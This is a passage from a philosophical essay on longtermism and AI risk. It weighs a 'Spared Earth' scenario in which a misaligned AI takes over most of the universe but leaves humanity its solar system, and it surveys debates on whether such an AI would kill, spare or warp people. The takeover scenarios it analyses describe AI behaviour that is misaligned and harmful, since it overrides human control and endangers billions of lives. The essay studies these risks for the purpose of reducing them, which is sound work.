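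Curran also says her argument is not limited to dangers that were already unlikely, because the claims are weakened by how little one can do about the danger, whatever its size. She makes an exception for plans that are likely to succeed, such as leaving money in a trust for future people.

Her answer seems right for a single donor but, like ignoring very small chances, causes problems when many people act separately. Suppose the country faces a 2% risk instead, and 20,000 philanthropists can each lower it by five in ten million. If all of them fund the research, they lower the risk by one percentage point and save a million lives in expectation. If each pays for ten patients, they save 200,000. Her answer implies that each philanthropist, considering only their own contribution, must choose the patients. A government that controlled all the money could offer each citizen a one-percentage-point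 reduction in the risk of death. Many people would think it permissible to refuse to take a 1% risk of dying to save a stranger. If they are right, the citizens' claims are relevant and the government should fund the research. It would be strange if the right use of the money depended on how many people controlled it.

Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. She accepts that readers could draw opposite conclusions from this. Readers confident that nobody should let the man on the track die may become sceptical of longtermism. Others will take the same argument as evidence against limits on aggregation, especially since those limits would also rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters. Curran finds it hard to give up either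 the judgment about the train or the permission to guard against catastrophes, and suspects that no moral theory can consistently include both.

Limits on aggregation can favour quality of life over survival. The strong world government would spare each person alive now a 1% chance of death but make every later life, say, 5% worse. Measured in whole lives, each later person's claim is about five times as strong as each present person's. Both kinds of claim are relevant, and later people have the stronger case if they greatly outnumber present people. But the government would also change who is born, so under most complaint theories only the eight billion people alive now would have claims. Curran sets this identity problem aside because she means her argument to work even if future people have claims like anyone else's.

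## An AI that takes most of the universe and spares the Earth

A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, might take control of the world and let people live. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this with how humans have treated giant pandas. People took most of the pandas' land, grew fond of them, and set aside reserves. The species survives, but people decide how large the reserves are and how long they last. If an AI conserved humans this way and made the rest of the future nearly worthless, MacAskill and Assadi would call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

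In *Spared Earth*, a more generous AI leaves people the whole solar system, never interferes with them, and uses every other star for its own purposes. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), many who expect superintelligent AI think the outcome will be all or nothing. Views differ on whether *Spared Earth* is close to all or close to nothing.

### Three valuations

On a linear view, *Spared Earth* is worth at most 10⁻²², the same as common-sense utopia, which also uses a single star system. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so if the AI left people only that light, and value were proportional to energy, the figure would be below 10⁻³¹.

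If value has an upper limit and that limit is low enough, *Spared Earth* may come close to it. The scenario leaves people free to create common-sense utopia in their own solar system. Someone who values that utopia at 0.8 should value *Spared Earth* nearly as highly, provided the AI does no great harm elsewhere. A reserve in which the AI decided how people lived would be worth less.

*Spared Earth* may preserve nearly everything that people now alive care about. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a short essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares answered that many people say this but would change their minds on reflection. Some may, but a parent who puts a child's life before ten billion galaxies isn't obviously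 confused.

On the linear valuation, *Spared Earth* can be an existential catastrophe and still be far better than extinction. If the future had an expected value of 0.1 before the takeover, *Spared Earth* removes all but one part in 10²¹ of the value that extinction would remove, so the loss exceeds any threshold Greaves might set. But the definition measures only the fraction of value lost, and 10¹⁷ people could still live in the solar system over the next billion years, which extinction would prevent. On the bounded view, the value falls only from 0.85 to 0.8, a loss of 6%, so *Spared Earth* isn't an existential catastrophe.

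Soares worked out his own ranking of futures with his colleague Rob Bensinger. It compares each future with an empty universe and covers all the resources that Earth-originating life could reach.

| Outcome | How good it is |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Achieves less, but is at least as good as splendid civilisations of ordinary humans everywhere |
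| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling the same space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than emptiness, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than emptiness |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

If the AI's machines feel nothing, *Spared Earth* seems to belong under "Unconscious Meh", because one inhabited system contains very little experience on this scale. A future in which the same machines kill everyone belongs there too. The ranking is useful for judging what became of the universe, but not for judging whether eight billion people survive.

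### Whether the AI's own future could have value

If the machines did have feelings, *Spared Earth* could rise to "Conscious Meh" or higher. Some people who work on AI think its future might matter as much as ours. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI with rewards), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds.

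Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky respond to both men in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about minds of every kind and hope people will one day build new ones. But they argue that a superintelligence might have no feelings, and that even if it did, it probably wouldn't want to fill the galaxies with flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI uses up galaxy after galaxy staging intricate puppet shows that nobody watches. Most possible minds don't value diversity, so anyone who wants a universe full of strange civilisations has reason not to hand it to the first AI that could seize it.

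Soares has debated this with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* (2024) includes their exchange and a related one between Christiano and Oliver Habryka. When Soares asked him to paraphrase the opposing view, Christiano said that stories about endless paperclips work only because their premises are so unrealistic, and that an AI's desires might be as varied and peculiar as ours. Still paraphrasing, he added that our ancestors' values gave way to ours, and that if our positions were reversed, we would want the AI to treat us decently. Christiano also reported that Sutton agrees it would be better, other things being equal, to hand the future to digital copies of humans than to powerful AI, but worries that people would in practice try to keep AIs as slaves.

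Whoever is right, on a linear view the value of the AI's own future does not affect how much better it is for the AI to spare people than to kill them. Suppose the AI's use of the galaxies has a value of 0.04. A future in which the AI kills everyone is then worth 0.04, and *Spared Earth* is worth 0.04 plus 10⁻²², so sparing people still adds 10⁻²². The takeover itself becomes less bad, however. If people could otherwise have expected a future worth 0.1, the takeover loses 60% of that value instead of nearly all of it.

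On a bounded view, happy machines in other galaxies would have the same odd effect as distant aliens. If they brought total value close to its upper limit, sparing humanity would add almost nothing.

### Whether an AI could have enough

People who expect the AI to spare us often point out how big the universe is. Yudkowsky responds to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). An AI might surround the Sun with collectors to use all its light. If it left a gap for the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light, the same fraction as $77 out of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky gives as the wealth of the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but this gives him no reason to do so.

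An indifferent AI would also have reasons to take the Earth. As Soares points out, it needn't choose between our planet and the rest of the universe, because it can have both. Even if the AI had no use for the biosphere, life on Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival.

*Can the AI be satisfied*, another page from the book's online resources, argues that the AI probably wouldn't stop wanting more after getting a certain amount. People want only so much oxygen, but most also want things that have no natural limit, such as a better world, so their desires as a whole are never satisfied. Similarly, if an AI had many desires and only one was limitless, it would put all its remaining resources into that one. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep using resources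 to make sure the car was red and to stop anyone from painting it blue.

An AI whose goals required only a few solar systems could still be deadly, since it would start on Earth and might make the planet uninhabitable while gathering material. Yudkowsky and Soares compare our position with that of chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wishes them harm, but they are endangered because humans also want land and wood.

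Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI designed to satisfice would remain that way, because building a successor that maximises is one way to get a good enough result. A satisficer could do this, but it might not, since doing nothing might also be good enough. His argument from competition is stronger. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would count it as a failure and build a more ambitious one.

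### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano agrees that the AI would need some reason to spare people, but thinks a very weak one might be enough. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by about a month, and that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Bostrom's figures for the loss from delay give a similar result. If a delay of ten million years loses 1% of what is available, a month's delay loses about one part in 12 billion.

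A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano says people would spend far more than that on many minor concerns, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If sparing humans takes such a small share of an AI's resources, even a faint preference about them would matter more than the resources it would gain by killing them. That preference could be for killing them, so the AI's attitude matters much more than its need for resources.

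In the 2024 collection, Christiano argues that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, give more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what those creatures want. Someone who is confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth is therefore confident that it would be a million times less kind than humans. If the AI's preferences are as messy as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, they are also more likely to include some kindness.

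The argument that an AI could never be satisfied involves the same messiness, and both conclusions may be true. An AI with a limitless desire for computing power might also have a small, limited wish for people to be all right. It would satisfy that wish if it cared more about people being all right than about the computing power it could get from a trillionth of its resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's values are unlikely to combine in this way. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose that an AI does value "free people getting what they want" and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might want to edit the humans it kept, just as humans who love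 nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony.

Christiano finds this kind of failure less likely. He argues that if the creatures you are trying to help hate your plan, you would naturally try another, and that you can leave them alone without a complete theory of what is good for them. Soares replied that people might agree to each change in turn and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Conitzer raises a related problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, arguing that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to follow the instructions.

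Habryka objects that kindness may not survive reflection. A more thoughtful AI might see no reason to favour the people who happen to exist over all the minds it could create. Christiano doubts that humans would abandon almost all their kindness in this way if they had time to think, and sees no reason to be sure that an AI would.

The two sides also disagree about how strongly human kindness suggests that other minds will be kind. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano takes Yudkowsky to believe that human kindness depended on so many accidents that aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice, and AI trained by machine learning almost no chance. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some causes of kindness of their own. He does find one argument for a difference between humans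 and AI compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever, and long training in situations where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

Soares said the debate had moved him slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing people alive but warp them, and he was willing to put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more. But the resources for the 2025 book still call it an illusion to hope that humanity would be left a small, pleasant share of the universe. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Another commenter on Soares's essay later settled on a 40% chance that more than half of all people die and a 20% chance that more than 99% do.

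These figures are guesses, and one species is a small sample. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to be certain that everyone would die. It is less reassuring about how the survivors would live, because the best evidence for slight concern is how humans treat animals, and that treatment has been bad for chimpanzees and cows.

### Trade

People could also give an AI a reason to spare them by offering something in return. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the richer country needs 26 hours of work to supply itself with hot dogs and buns, and the poorer one needs 50. Trade reduces this to 25 hours for the richer country and 45 for the poorer one.

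But the law covers only the choice between trading with another country and leaving it alone, not the option of taking its land. If people could use the Earth's sunlight to make something worth 1 to the AI, and the AI could use it to make something worth 1,000, the AI would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

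Trade is more promising if people have something the AI can't just take. Christiano suggests that humans who keep control of the future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, then reward those that behave kindly. An AI that really had taken over couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare people in case it was. Habryka notes that this requires some chance that humans keep control, since otherwise they would have nothing to offer.

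MacAskill wants people to offer AIs a deal before any takeover. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that developers should make AIs very averse to risk and pay them for their work, and that societies need institutions that let humans make credible contracts with AIs. An AI that valued its second star much less than its first might prefer a guaranteed small share of the universe to an even chance of everything or nothing. Under such a deal, people would keep most of the universe.

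The plan depends on whether an AI's desires can level off, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Each side must also believe the other will keep the contract. People could enforce it only while they still had enough power, and the AI would have to trust people to keep their side of it once they no longer needed the AI's cooperation.

### How much effort to spend on a small share

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and, if it happens, a 50% chance that the AI spares everyone. The table compares raising the chance that the AI spares everyone to 60% with lowering the chance of a takeover to 19%. It assumes that a future without a takeover is worth 0.1 on the linear view, 0.85 on the bounded view and 1 to people now alive. For people now alive, a takeover that spares them is worth 0.9.

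| View | Value of *Spared Earth* | Ten points more chance of being spared | One point less chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.001 |
| Bounded | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.0045 |
| People now alive | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.0055 |

On the linear view, securing a small share is worth almost no effort, because making a takeover less likely by one part in 10²² would do more good. On the other two views, raising the chance that humanity is safe after a takeover by ten percentage points is worth as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by between three and four points. An improvement of that size could justify a serious research programme if anyone knew how to achieve it.

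Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. If so, a small share of the universe is no easy fallback, and anyone who could secure one could probably secure much more. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about energy. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that cared about people could keep them alive even if the solar system were small. He and Soares would not regard a small share as success, and call it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" for people to lose all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe.

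Christiano thinks people already have a fair chance of being spared, and he sees conflict as the main threat to that. AIs at war with one another might strip the Earth to gain a few days' advantage, and a weak AI might kill many people because it had no safer way to win. Work on securing a small share for humanity would therefore focus more on preventing such conflicts than on how the AI feels about humans. But Christiano says his estimate hardly affects how much he cares about the risk from AI, because a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptable, and because he also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation. MacAskill's contracts could be worth pursuing under all three valuations because they might prevent the takeover itself.

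The valuations conflict more sharply if a policy makes takeover more likely but less deadly. Suppose a training method raises the chance of a takeover from 20% to 25%, and the chance that people are spared if one happens from 50% to 90%. For people now alive, the expected value rises from 0.89 to about 0.95. On the linear view, it falls from 0.08 to 0.075, a loss of one sixteenth of the future's expected value. Theories that limit how far small claims add up would probably favor the method because the lives of people now alive are at stake, especially if those who would never be born have no claims.
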